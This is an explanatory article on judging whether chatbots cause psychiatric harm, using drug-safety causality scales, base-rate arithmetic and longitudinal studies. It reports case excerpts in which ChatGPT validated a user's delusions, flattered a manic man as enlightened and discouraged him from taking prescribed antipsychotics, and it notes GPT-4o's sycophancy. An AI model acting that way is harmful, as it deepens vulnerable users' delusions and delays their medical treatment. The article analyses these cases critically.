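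An excerpt can make a chatbot look better or worse than the full log does. The best-known line from Ms. A's log is the chatbot's assurance that she was not crazy. The chatbot also warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had also pressed it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information about him. OpenAI has complained of selective quotation in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

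Doctors often have no log. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. In the Danish case, the treating psychiatrist read the log only months after the man's discharge. The log showed how grandiose his beliefs had been and led to a firmer diagnosis of mania. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford planned a study for 2026 that would compare patients' logs with their treatment records, partly to look for signs of an approaching crisis.

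Even a complete log of a conversation may leave out relevant context, such as the user's other chats or standing instructions the user gave the chatbot elsewhere. A log also shows what the chatbot wrote but not how it affected the user, and a person developing psychosis may read encouragement into almost anything.

### How causality scales work

Drug-safety specialists have faced the same problem for decades, and have tried to make their judgements more consistent by using standard scales. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused an adverse reaction. Two in frequent use are the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC system.

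The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, is a questionnaire with ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points, for a total between −4 and +13. A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful". The instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, are strict in places. For example, recovery earns no point if it followed a non-specific treatment.

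The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. An assessor weighs the whole case, without scoring points, and picks one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (awaiting more information) or unassessable. The published guidance is deliberately loose.

Neither method is very reliable. Assessors often disagree, and even perfect agreement would not show that they were right. When Mouton and colleagues gave 48 suspected drug reactions to pairs of experienced assessors, the pairs agreed on 34 using the WHO-UMC categories and on only 22 using a newer flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale. One assessor tended to choose "probable" with both methods, and another tended to choose "unlikely". LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale itself to 225 suspected liver injuries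 and agreed on 45%.

### Ms. A on the Naranjo scale

Pierre and colleagues did not score their patient. The table applies the LiverTox instructions to her first episode, with the chatbot in place of the drug.

| Item | Yes | No | Ms. A | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusive earlier reports | +1 | 0 | 0 | Hers was among the first |
| 2. Reaction followed exposure | +2 | −1 | +2 | Her conviction grew during the conversation |
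| 3. Improved after stopping | +1 | 0 | 0 | She also received antipsychotics |
| 4. Returned on re-exposure | +2 | −1 | 0 | Medicines and sleep had changed too |
| 5. Another cause sufficient alone | −1 | +2 | −1 | Lost sleep could have fuelled a manic psychosis |
| 6. Returned on placebo | −1 | +1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 7. Toxic level in the body | +1 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose | +1 | 0 | 0 | More chatting also meant less sleep |
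| 9. Similar reaction in the past | +1 | 0 | 0 | She had not used chatbots before |
| 10. Objective evidence of the reaction | +1 | 0 | +1 | Hospital staff observed the psychosis |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **Possible** |

A total of 2 is "possible", which seems about right, but other assessors could reach different verdicts from the same material. One who thought the delusion might have begun before the first message would enter 0 for item 2, lowering the total to 0, or "doubtful". A more generous assessor could count later case reports under item 1, accept the relapse under item 4, call the rival causes unresolved under item 5 and treat the long night of chatting as evidence of a dose effect. That would raise the total to 7, or "probable".

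LiverTox advises scoring each suspect separately. Methylphenidate scores 3. It gets the same marks as the chatbot on nine items and one extra point on item 1, because psychosis is already a known side effect of stimulants. Under the usual rule, the highest-scoring suspect is considered the cause, so the stimulant would be blamed only because doctors have known about it for longer. The instructions also say that assessors should consider interactions between suspects, but no item gives points for an interaction.

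### What does not carry over to conversations

Items 6 and 7, on placebo response and blood tests, have no counterpart for chatbots. A chatbot that gave bland replies would still be a conversation partner, so it could not serve as a placebo, and no blood test can detect exposure to ChatGPT. A case also scores nothing on item 1 while good reports are scarce. The maximum score is therefore 10 points, and a rating of "definite" requires 9.

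A man became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, which he had started taking after consulting ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. His symptoms subsided after he stopped taking it and received treatment. The blood test and his recovery are strong evidence that bromide made him ill, but the evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is much weaker because his doctors never saw the chat log.

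Dose is also hard to define for a conversation. An hour of chat about recipes is a different exposure from an hour about a dead brother, and the user writes part of the conversation. The scale's test for re-exposure assumes a similar dose of the same drug, but Ms. A relapsed while using a different model. Timing is also less informative than it is for a drug, because mania can greatly increase how much someone types, while most patients keep taking the prescribed number of tablets.

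LiverTox's instruction not to treat a susceptibility factor as an alternative cause does carry over well. Ms. A's magical thinking may have made her easier to persuade, but it had not made her psychotic in 26 years, so an assessor should not deduct a point for it.

The scale's biggest gap is that it does not score what the chatbot wrote. Item 10 covers only evidence that the reaction occurred, so a log in which the chatbot invented the whole delusion would earn no more points than one in which it argued against every part of it. The WHO-UMC system is better here because an assessor can weigh the log, but the result depends more on the assessor.

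### A case in which the chatbot was not the primary cause

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He also talked at length to ChatGPT, again running GPT-4o, about what he believed was a spiritual awakening.

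The published excerpts are more extravagant than anything in Ms. A's case report. ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He does not ask for flattery in the transcript, though Shah and Morrin note that he could have done so in another chat.

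They still judged the drugs to be the more likely cause, and called the chatbot one of several interacting factors. The order of events supports this judgment, because the conversation in the transcript began after he had taken the drugs. Both the drugs and the lack of sleep are also associated with mania in their own right. His log looks worse than Ms. A's, but the other possible causes were also stronger in his case, so the amount of validation in a log is a poor guide to how much that validation contributed.

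The chatbot then discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused it and told them that the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. The evidence that the chatbot caused his mania is weak, but there is fairly good evidence that it helped delay his treatment. It therefore seems better to judge the onset of an illness, its worsening and the refusal of treatment as separate harms.

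As with Ms. A, stopping use did not isolate the chatbot's effect. Ward staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan and he improved over the next two weeks, but by then he was taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and had stopped using drugs. He called his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He later tried the same prompt in a different model, and its reply suggested that he see a doctor.

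### Searching clinical notes

Hospital records contain many more cases than anyone has written up, and researchers have begun to search for them. Aarhus University's *New research* reports the results of a Danish study led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. His team searched more than 10 million notes from the records of about 54,000 patients who had been in contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings supplied by ChatGPT.

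The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and agreed that 38 patients had notes compatible with harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms, practise a kind of talking therapy or feel less lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

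A keyword search like this can show that clinicians are coming across such cases and what sorts of harm they involve, but not how common the harm is. The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "the AI". A doctor is also more likely to write down that a patient uses ChatGPT when it seems to be a problem, so 38 in 126 is not the rate of harm among psychiatric patients who use chatbots.

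The search also can't establish cause. The researchers' criteria included cases where the chatbot was merely the object of a delusion, which can happen with any technology. They also couldn't know how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot. Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. There may well be many more, but the study can't show how many.

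A newer American study has the same weakness but sorts its cases more finely. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use appeared to have worsened. Using Torous's four roles, they classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6 and a catalyst in 3.

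Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but doctors also tend to take a fuller history during a first episode, so they may be more likely to learn about the chatbot.

### Cases in the news

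News reports, where most people learn about these harms, attribute them more confidently and on weaker evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a coded attribution, 45 (73.8%) blamed mainly the AI system's behaviour, and another 8 blamed the company or its design choices. The main evidence was a chat log or screenshots in 34 of the 61, and police or medical documents in only one. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned other possible explanations.

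Journalists used the word "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles and wrote outright that the AI had "caused" the harm in only 5. The figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The review's abstract reports suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the 61 articles covered only 36 cases.

A case has to pass through several filters before it reaches a newspaper:

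- The outcome is usually terrible. Someone who spent a bad month with a chatbot and then recovered is unlikely to make the news.
- Someone has found the log and thought that it looked damning. Families who find nothing alarming have less reason to call a reporter.
- There is often a lawsuit, which gives journalists documents, named parties and a ready-made account of what happened. Of the 45 articles coded for legal action, 42 mentioned one.
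- The medical history is often missing. In 38 of the 71 articles it was unreported or unknown.

Hudon's search narrowed the cases further by looking for articles that combined AI with words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", so every case in the collection involves both a chatbot and a crisis. The collection includes no heavy users who stayed well and no one who fell ill without a chatbot. It could therefore look much the same whether chatbots had caused most of the 36 crises or very few of them. Although 51 of the articles concerned ChatGPT, this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its competitors, because it has far more users than most of them.

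Academic research does not yet make up for the limits of records, chat logs and news reports. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which only 7 focused on AI psychosis. It describes press reports and untested legal allegations as neither representative nor causal evidence.

### Why early reports still deserve attention

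The reports still deserve attention. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, Hudon himself points to thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea around 1960. Reports of individual babies with birth defects came before epidemiological studies confirmed the link, and the disaster led to modern drug-safety monitoring. If doctors had waited for a large study before warning about the drug, more women would have taken it.

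Thalidomide was typical in this respect. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how doctors had discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. But he started from reactions already known to be important, so his result doesn't show that most anecdotal reports turn out to be right. Because false alarms were a concern, he had earlier checked how 52 first reports from 1963, 47 of them essentially anecdotal, had held up after 18 years (*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, 1982).

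Suspicions can also go unexamined. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up research on 56 suspected drug reactions that earlier studies had picked out from reporting databases, and found no detailed evaluation of any.

One response is to collect chatbot cases the way regulators collect suspected drug reactions. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a category for any unintended negative psychological or social outcome that follows interaction with a digital system, with no assumption about cause. The description of each event would cover the kind of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerabilities and the features of the system. Ms. A's case suggests adding the model version, the complete log, any changes in sleep and medication, with dates, and what happened when use stopped.

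A single report would rarely be enough. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that its staff typically need more than one to identify a safety signal. They then assess the reports together using the statistician Austin Bradford Hill's criteria, which include how strong and consistent an association is and whether more exposure brings more harm.

Thalidomide was an easier case in that the limb defects it caused were otherwise so rare that a handful of affected babies was enough to raise suspicion. Psychosis and suicide were common long before chatbots, so even a large number of reports means little without an estimate of how many users would have been affected anyway.

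## Counting cases against what would be expected anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide every day even if it had no effect on suicide risk. According to World Health Organization data cited by Fortune (2025), about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. In October 2025, the newsletter Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If ChatGPT has no effect and its users die by suicide at the average rate, we would expect 800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year among them, or about 1,400 a week.

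The same calculation applies to psychosis. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled earlier studies and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Among 800 million people, that rate would produce about 213,000 first episodes a year. Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in the days before they fell ill because they talked to it every week, and some of their logs would contain their first delusions.

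The number of weekly users had grown to about 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

| Weekly users | Suicides a year | Suicides a week | First psychotic episodes a year | First psychotic episodes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 72,000 | 1,400 | 213,000 | 4,100 |
| 1.2 billion | 108,000 | 2,100 | 319,000 | 6,100 |

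User growth alone raises these figures. ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so by December the expected number of suicides among users had risen by about a third, regardless of what the chatbot wrote. A rising number of cases in the news is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have become more dangerous.

### Where "1,500 a week" comes from

The best-known estimate comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them were ChatGPT users, roughly 1,500 people a week might have talked to it and killed themselves anyway. About 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT at the time. His figure of 15,000 is slightly high, since 720,000 suicides a year is about 13,800 a week, but his result is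 close to the 1,400 above.

Altman's figure estimates how many of the people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT, and it did not come from OpenAI's logs. He was expressing regret that ChatGPT had probably failed to save these people, which is different from having harmed them. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* presented the figure as a warning that as many as 1,500 people a week might be at risk, and said that they might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before they died. The estimate can't support that, because it includes users whatever they discussed, and many may only ever have asked about homework or recipes.

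Anyone who goes further and says that ChatGPT causes 1,500 deaths a week is making the first of the two common errors with base rates, which is to count expected cases as caused ones. By the same reasoning, any other product that a tenth of humanity uses, such as a popular toothpaste, would also cause 1,500 deaths a week.

### How users differ from the general population

The rate of 9 per 100,000 is an average for the whole world population, and ChatGPT's users differ from that population, probably most importantly in age. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population but rarely die by suicide, and few of them probably use ChatGPT. Excluding them raises the rate to about 12 per 100,000, or 144,000 expected suicides a year among 1.2 billion users.

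The sex ratio of users has little effect on the expected suicide rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) estimates from first names that women now account for most of ChatGPT's use. Worldwide, men die by suicide about twice as often as women, at very roughly 12 and 6 per 100,000. If 55% of users were women, the expected rate would be 8.7 per 100,000, compared with 9 for an even split.

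Location is harder to adjust for. The American suicide rate of around 14 per 100,000 would be the wrong one to apply to all users, since more than half now mainly use a language other than English, and use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. Depending on the adjustments, roughly 100,000 to 170,000 suicides a year would be expected among 1.2 billion users.

Users' ages raise the expected number of psychosis cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that early symptoms of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, which are also the ages of heaviest AI use. It adds that people at high risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media in general. If users developed psychosis at twice the general rate for these reasons, about 640,000 of them would have a first episode each year, even if the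 chatbot contributed nothing.

These are all expected counts. Testing whether ChatGPT does harm would require an observed count to compare them with, and there doesn't seem to be one. OpenAI doesn't routinely learn which of its users have died or been hospitalized, and death certificates don't record who used a chatbot.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The nearest thing to an observed count comes from OpenAI's own logs. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. With 1.2 billion users, the same percentages would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. However, OpenAI called its figures initial and warned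 that they might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of a worrying conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's ordinary traffic matched them. The figures therefore depend on what people typed. A novelist drafting a paranoid character could be counted in the 0.07%, while a man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him but asks ChatGPT only about football would not be.

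Measurement error is a serious problem for something this rare. Suppose that 100 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, about 600 people. It would flag 690 users per million, or 0.07%, and 87% of the flags would be wrong. These inputs are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't say how many of its flags are correct.

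The 0.07% would not measure incidence, the number of people who newly fall ill over a period, even if the detector were perfect. It includes people who have had schizophrenia for twenty years, and the same person can count again every week. The figure is also lower than the share of people who have schizophrenia, which the World Health Organization estimates at about 1 in 300, or 0.33%. That doesn't suggest that ChatGPT protects anyone, because most people with schizophrenia won't show signs of it to a chatbot in a given week.

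The suicide figure is similar. Platformer set it beside an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, 0.24% of the age group would still have them in an average week, which is more than OpenAI's 0.15%. Thoughts are more common than plans, and most users are not young Americans, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude. But it suggests that one should expect a very large number of suicidal conversations on a product with this many users.

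The estimates are not evidence about cause either, because they describe users' distress without comparing it with that of similar people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in both categories. This figure is useful for understanding the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many users came to harm before or after the update.

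Researchers can misread these numbers too. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% of patients "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but these figures do not seem comparable. Theirs covers patients at one American medical centre over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% covers users worldwide in a single week and is about five times as large. The resemblance to the 0.01% is a coincidence, since that is a share of messages. The paper also describes its denominator inconsistently, first as everyone receiving mental health care and then as people diagnosed with psychosis, which would be a much smaller group.

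### Relative risk and the probability of causation

Someone who obtained an observed count would usually use it to calculate a relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among comparable people who were not exposed. If 30 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users became psychotic in a year, and 20 in every 100,000 similar non-users did, the relative risk would be 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5.

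The same figures give a probability of causation, the chance that an exposed person's harm would not have happened without the exposure. Of the 30 cases among heavy users, 20 would have happened anyway and 10 are extra. Someone picked at random from the 30 therefore has a 10 in 30 chance, or 33%, of being an extra case. In general:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

A relative risk of 3.3 gives 2.3 ÷ 3.3, or 70%, for the isolated chatbot users in the earlier four-cell table. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives 50%, which is the origin of the "doubling of risk" rule of thumb that an exposure probably caused a person's illness if it at least doubles the risk. Strictly, the risk has to more than double before the probability passes 50%.

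The next table applies the formula to the 108,000 suicides expected each year among 1.2 billion users. The relative risks are invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Relative risk | Suicides a year | Extra suicides | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 109,080 | 1,080 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 162,000 | 54,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 216,000 | 108,000 | 50% |
| 3.3 | 356,400 | 248,400 | 70% |

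The second row shows how odd the doubling rule can be. A product that raised its users' risk by half would cause 54,000 extra deaths a year. Yet if each of the 162,000 families had only the relative risk to go on, the right answer to "did the chatbot probably cause this?" would be no in every case.

The last row is not plausible for users as a whole, because it would raise the number of suicides worldwide by about a third, an increase people would have noticed. It could still be true of a small group. Suppose that 1% of users, or 12 million people, talk to the chatbot for hours a day, that this makes them 3.3 times as likely to die by suicide, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone else. About 1,080 of them would have died by suicide anyway, and roughly 2,500 more would die because of the chatbot. Across all 1.2 billion users, the relative risk would be only 1.02, and the formula would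 give a probability of causation of about 2%. The average risk can therefore look reassuring even when the heaviest users are in serious danger, and a study that counts everyone who opened the app last week as "exposed" could easily miss that danger.

The probability also describes the group as a whole, not any particular member. For a given patient, evidence in the medical record and the chat log can make it much higher or lower.

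### Harms that the formula doesn't count

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), which is that the formula counts only the extra cases and misses those that would have happened later without the exposure. The comparisons that Gatto and Campbell criticised have the same problem.

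Suppose that 40 of 100,000 heavy users become psychotic within a year, and that 30 would have done so without the chatbot. The formula gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. But suppose also that 12 of the other 30 became ill in March because of the conversations, and would otherwise have become ill in October. The chatbot then played a part in 22 of the 40 cases, or 55%.

Protective effects can also hide harm. If chatbots drove 20 people in a group to suicide and talked 20 others out of it, the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero. This could realistically happen, since the Danish search of patient records found apparently constructive uses as well as harmful ones.

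So when the groups are comparable, (RR − 1) ÷ RR gives the smallest share of cases in which the exposure could have played a part. The true share might be much larger, and data on how many people fell ill can't show how much larger. Although a relative risk above 2 is good evidence that the exposure probably contributed to a typical case, the doubling rule can't be used to conclude from a relative risk below 2 that it probably didn't.

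When the groups are not comparable, the comparison can overstate the chatbot's effect. If heavy users were already sleeping badly before they started using the chatbot, they might have a relative risk of 1.5 for psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect.

### Attempts to count the cases

A few people have tried to estimate how common AI-associated psychosis is. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025) reports a survey by the blog's author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He asked readers to take it without telling them the subject, and 4,156 responded. Of these, 1.7% said that they or someone close to them (family, co-workers or their 100 closest friends) had shown signs of AI psychosis.

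To turn the answers into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He tested this seemingly flimsy method by also asking how many of the same people had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true figures of about 0.4% and 1.3%. That is decent evidence that 150 was a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that people can recognise psychosis in a co-worker, which is much harder than knowing his name.

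Alexander then sorted the 66 cases that respondents had described clearly enough. Six did not seem psychotic at all, such as people who treated an AI as a romantic partner. Of the other 60:

- 19 had a psychotic illness before they used AI.
- 19 had no such history but did have a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factors and had picked up some strange ideas, but were otherwise mostly normal.
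- 6 had no known risk factors and now seemed fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group, he estimated the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Because that estimate rests on only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 280,000, even if every respondent had described their friend accurately.

The base rate could also explain the six cases. Among 623,400 people, about 166 would be expected to have a first episode of psychosis each year even if chatbots didn't exist. If 4% of those 166 happened to be using a chatbot heavily when they fell ill, and their friends connected the two, that would account for all six cases. Alexander offered his figures only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They are still useful for estimating how often people notice psychosis and chatbot use together, but not how often the chatbot was the cause.

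Other, more recent counts are no easier to turn into a rate. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises reporting from January 2026 in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges the previous year. Her count has a denominator, but people sent for psychiatric evaluation after being charged with violent crimes are not typical chatbot users.

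A psychologist at Vanderbilt told the newspaper about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Bergson and colleagues found only 28 cases in the same institution's records over more than three years. This psychologist may see an unusual number of such patients, but it seems at least as likely that clinicians often don't mention the chatbot in their notes, in which case searches of medical records miss many cases.

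### Trends across whole populations

If chatbots were causing a great deal of psychosis or suicide, national rates should have risen as their use spread. No published study seems to have tested this yet. The closest evidence is in the Vanderbilt data, where 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this fits that model's documented sycophancy, but say their study can't establish cause. Far more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors' growing awareness may explain part of the pattern, as in the Danish notes.

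A flat trend would not show that chatbots cause no harm. If they caused psychosis at Alexander's strict rate, they would add about 1 case per 100,000 people to a background of 26.6, a 4% rise that is smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of the background rate. For suicide, a relative risk of 1.01 among 1.2 billion users would mean about 1,080 deaths a year on top of the 108,000 expected. Chance would typically move that total by about 330 in either direction, and recessions, new drugs and changes in how coroners classify deaths could move it by much more. A trend study could rule out effects as large as those in the lower rows of the table, but it could easily miss a thousand extra deaths.

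The second common error is to treat "within the base rate" as proof that the product had no effect. Sceptics of the scare stories are right about much of the arithmetic. *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense when you look at the numbers* (Masley, 2025) responds to articles such as one headlined "Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God". Even 50,000 such people would be only 1 in 16,000 of 800 million users, and religious delusions are far older than chatbots. A total like that would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

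But it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had caused several thousand of the delusions, either, because the expected count is an estimate with a wide margin of error, and a real effect can fit inside it. The base rate also explains only why some users become deluded or die, not why a chatbot told one of them that he had noticed a real pattern in the vans outside his flat. It can't show whether he would have stayed well if the chatbot had told him something else.

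To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to follow heavy users and a comparable group of non-users, and count how many in each fell ill. For suicide, the groups would have to be very large. Among 100,000 heavy users, a relative risk of 1.5 would mean about 13 or 14 deaths in a year instead of 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among a million, it would mean 135 instead of 90, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. But a bigger sample doesn't make the two groups comparable, and people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day may well have been lonelier than other people before they started.

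## Telling whether chatbots isolate people or isolated people turn to chatbots

Surveys have repeatedly linked loneliness with using a chatbot for company. In Gallup's survey of young people in 16 countries, respondents who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, according to Gault. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explained the link.

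The survey contains hints that loneliness leads some young people to AI and that other circumstances matter too. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and some of them probably open a chatbot for the same reason. Respondents who had none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about were also especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. A teenager without such friends or a trusted adult might be lonelier than her classmates and also more willing to confide in a chatbot, even if neither the loneliness nor the willingness caused the other.

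### Four explanations

Heavy chatbot use and loneliness could go together for four reasons:

- Use causes loneliness. Evenings with the chatbot replace evenings with friends, or other people come to seem like hard work.
- Loneliness causes use. This is reverse causation, and the chatbot may even be helping.
- A confounder causes both. Depression, a divorce or a move to a new city could leave someone lonely and also give him more time to chat.
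- Each feeds the other. A lonely person turns to the chatbot, sees less of other people, becomes lonelier, and uses it more.

A single survey can't separate these, but they predict different things when researchers follow the same people over time or take the chatbot away.

| Explanation | After someone's use rises | After someone becomes lonelier | If researchers take the chatbot away |
|---|---|---|---|
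| Use causes loneliness | Loneliness rises | Use stays the same | Loneliness falls |
| Loneliness causes use | Loneliness stays the same, or falls if the chatbot helps | Use rises | Loneliness stays the same, or rises if the chatbot was helping |
| A confounder causes both | No change, once researchers account for the confounder | No change, once researchers account for the confounder | Loneliness stays the same |
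| Each feeds the other | Loneliness rises | Use rises | Loneliness falls |

Timing alone may not show which explanation in the table is right. Suppose a breakup makes a woman lonely at once, and a month later she downloads a companion app because her evenings are free. Because her loneliness came first, it seems to have led to her chatbot use, although the breakup caused both. Loneliness and use might also increase each other. If this happens within days, surveys several months apart will show that both have risen but not which rose first.

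### Following people for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the most direct test of both directions. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so all the comparisons are observational.

The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose chatbot use increased tended to become lonelier afterwards. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to increase their chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

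In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes a loop in which loneliness leads people to AI companionship, which may then make them lonelier. That reading is reasonable, but a strong loop should have appeared in both directions on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed adult users of Character.AI for about a year, again without assigning anyone to anything. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later. Their later well-being was slightly lower, but the link was very weak. One standard deviation of extra use at the start went with well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later, and only the half of this that ran through continued use was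 statistically significant. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being to time with a chatbot replacing time with people. Heavier users at follow-up did spend less time with others in person. But the researchers measured that time only at follow-up, so this part of the study, like Gallup's survey, can't show whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people with fewer friends had more time for the chatbot.

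The study also lost 63% of its participants between surveys, from 1,182 in the first to 439 in the second. Most of those who dropped out had left the website that recruited them, but the most intensive users were less likely to return, and their outcomes matter most here. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but there may have been others.

Even careful institutions can present an association as a cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions may have contributed to this, as the headline suggests, but the finding fits equally well with people seeking more support because they were already doing badly.

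### Trials of a few days or weeks

Random assignment deals with both reverse causation and confounding because it doesn't depend on how lonely someone is. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, and not too many people dropped out, the randomised factor probably caused the difference.

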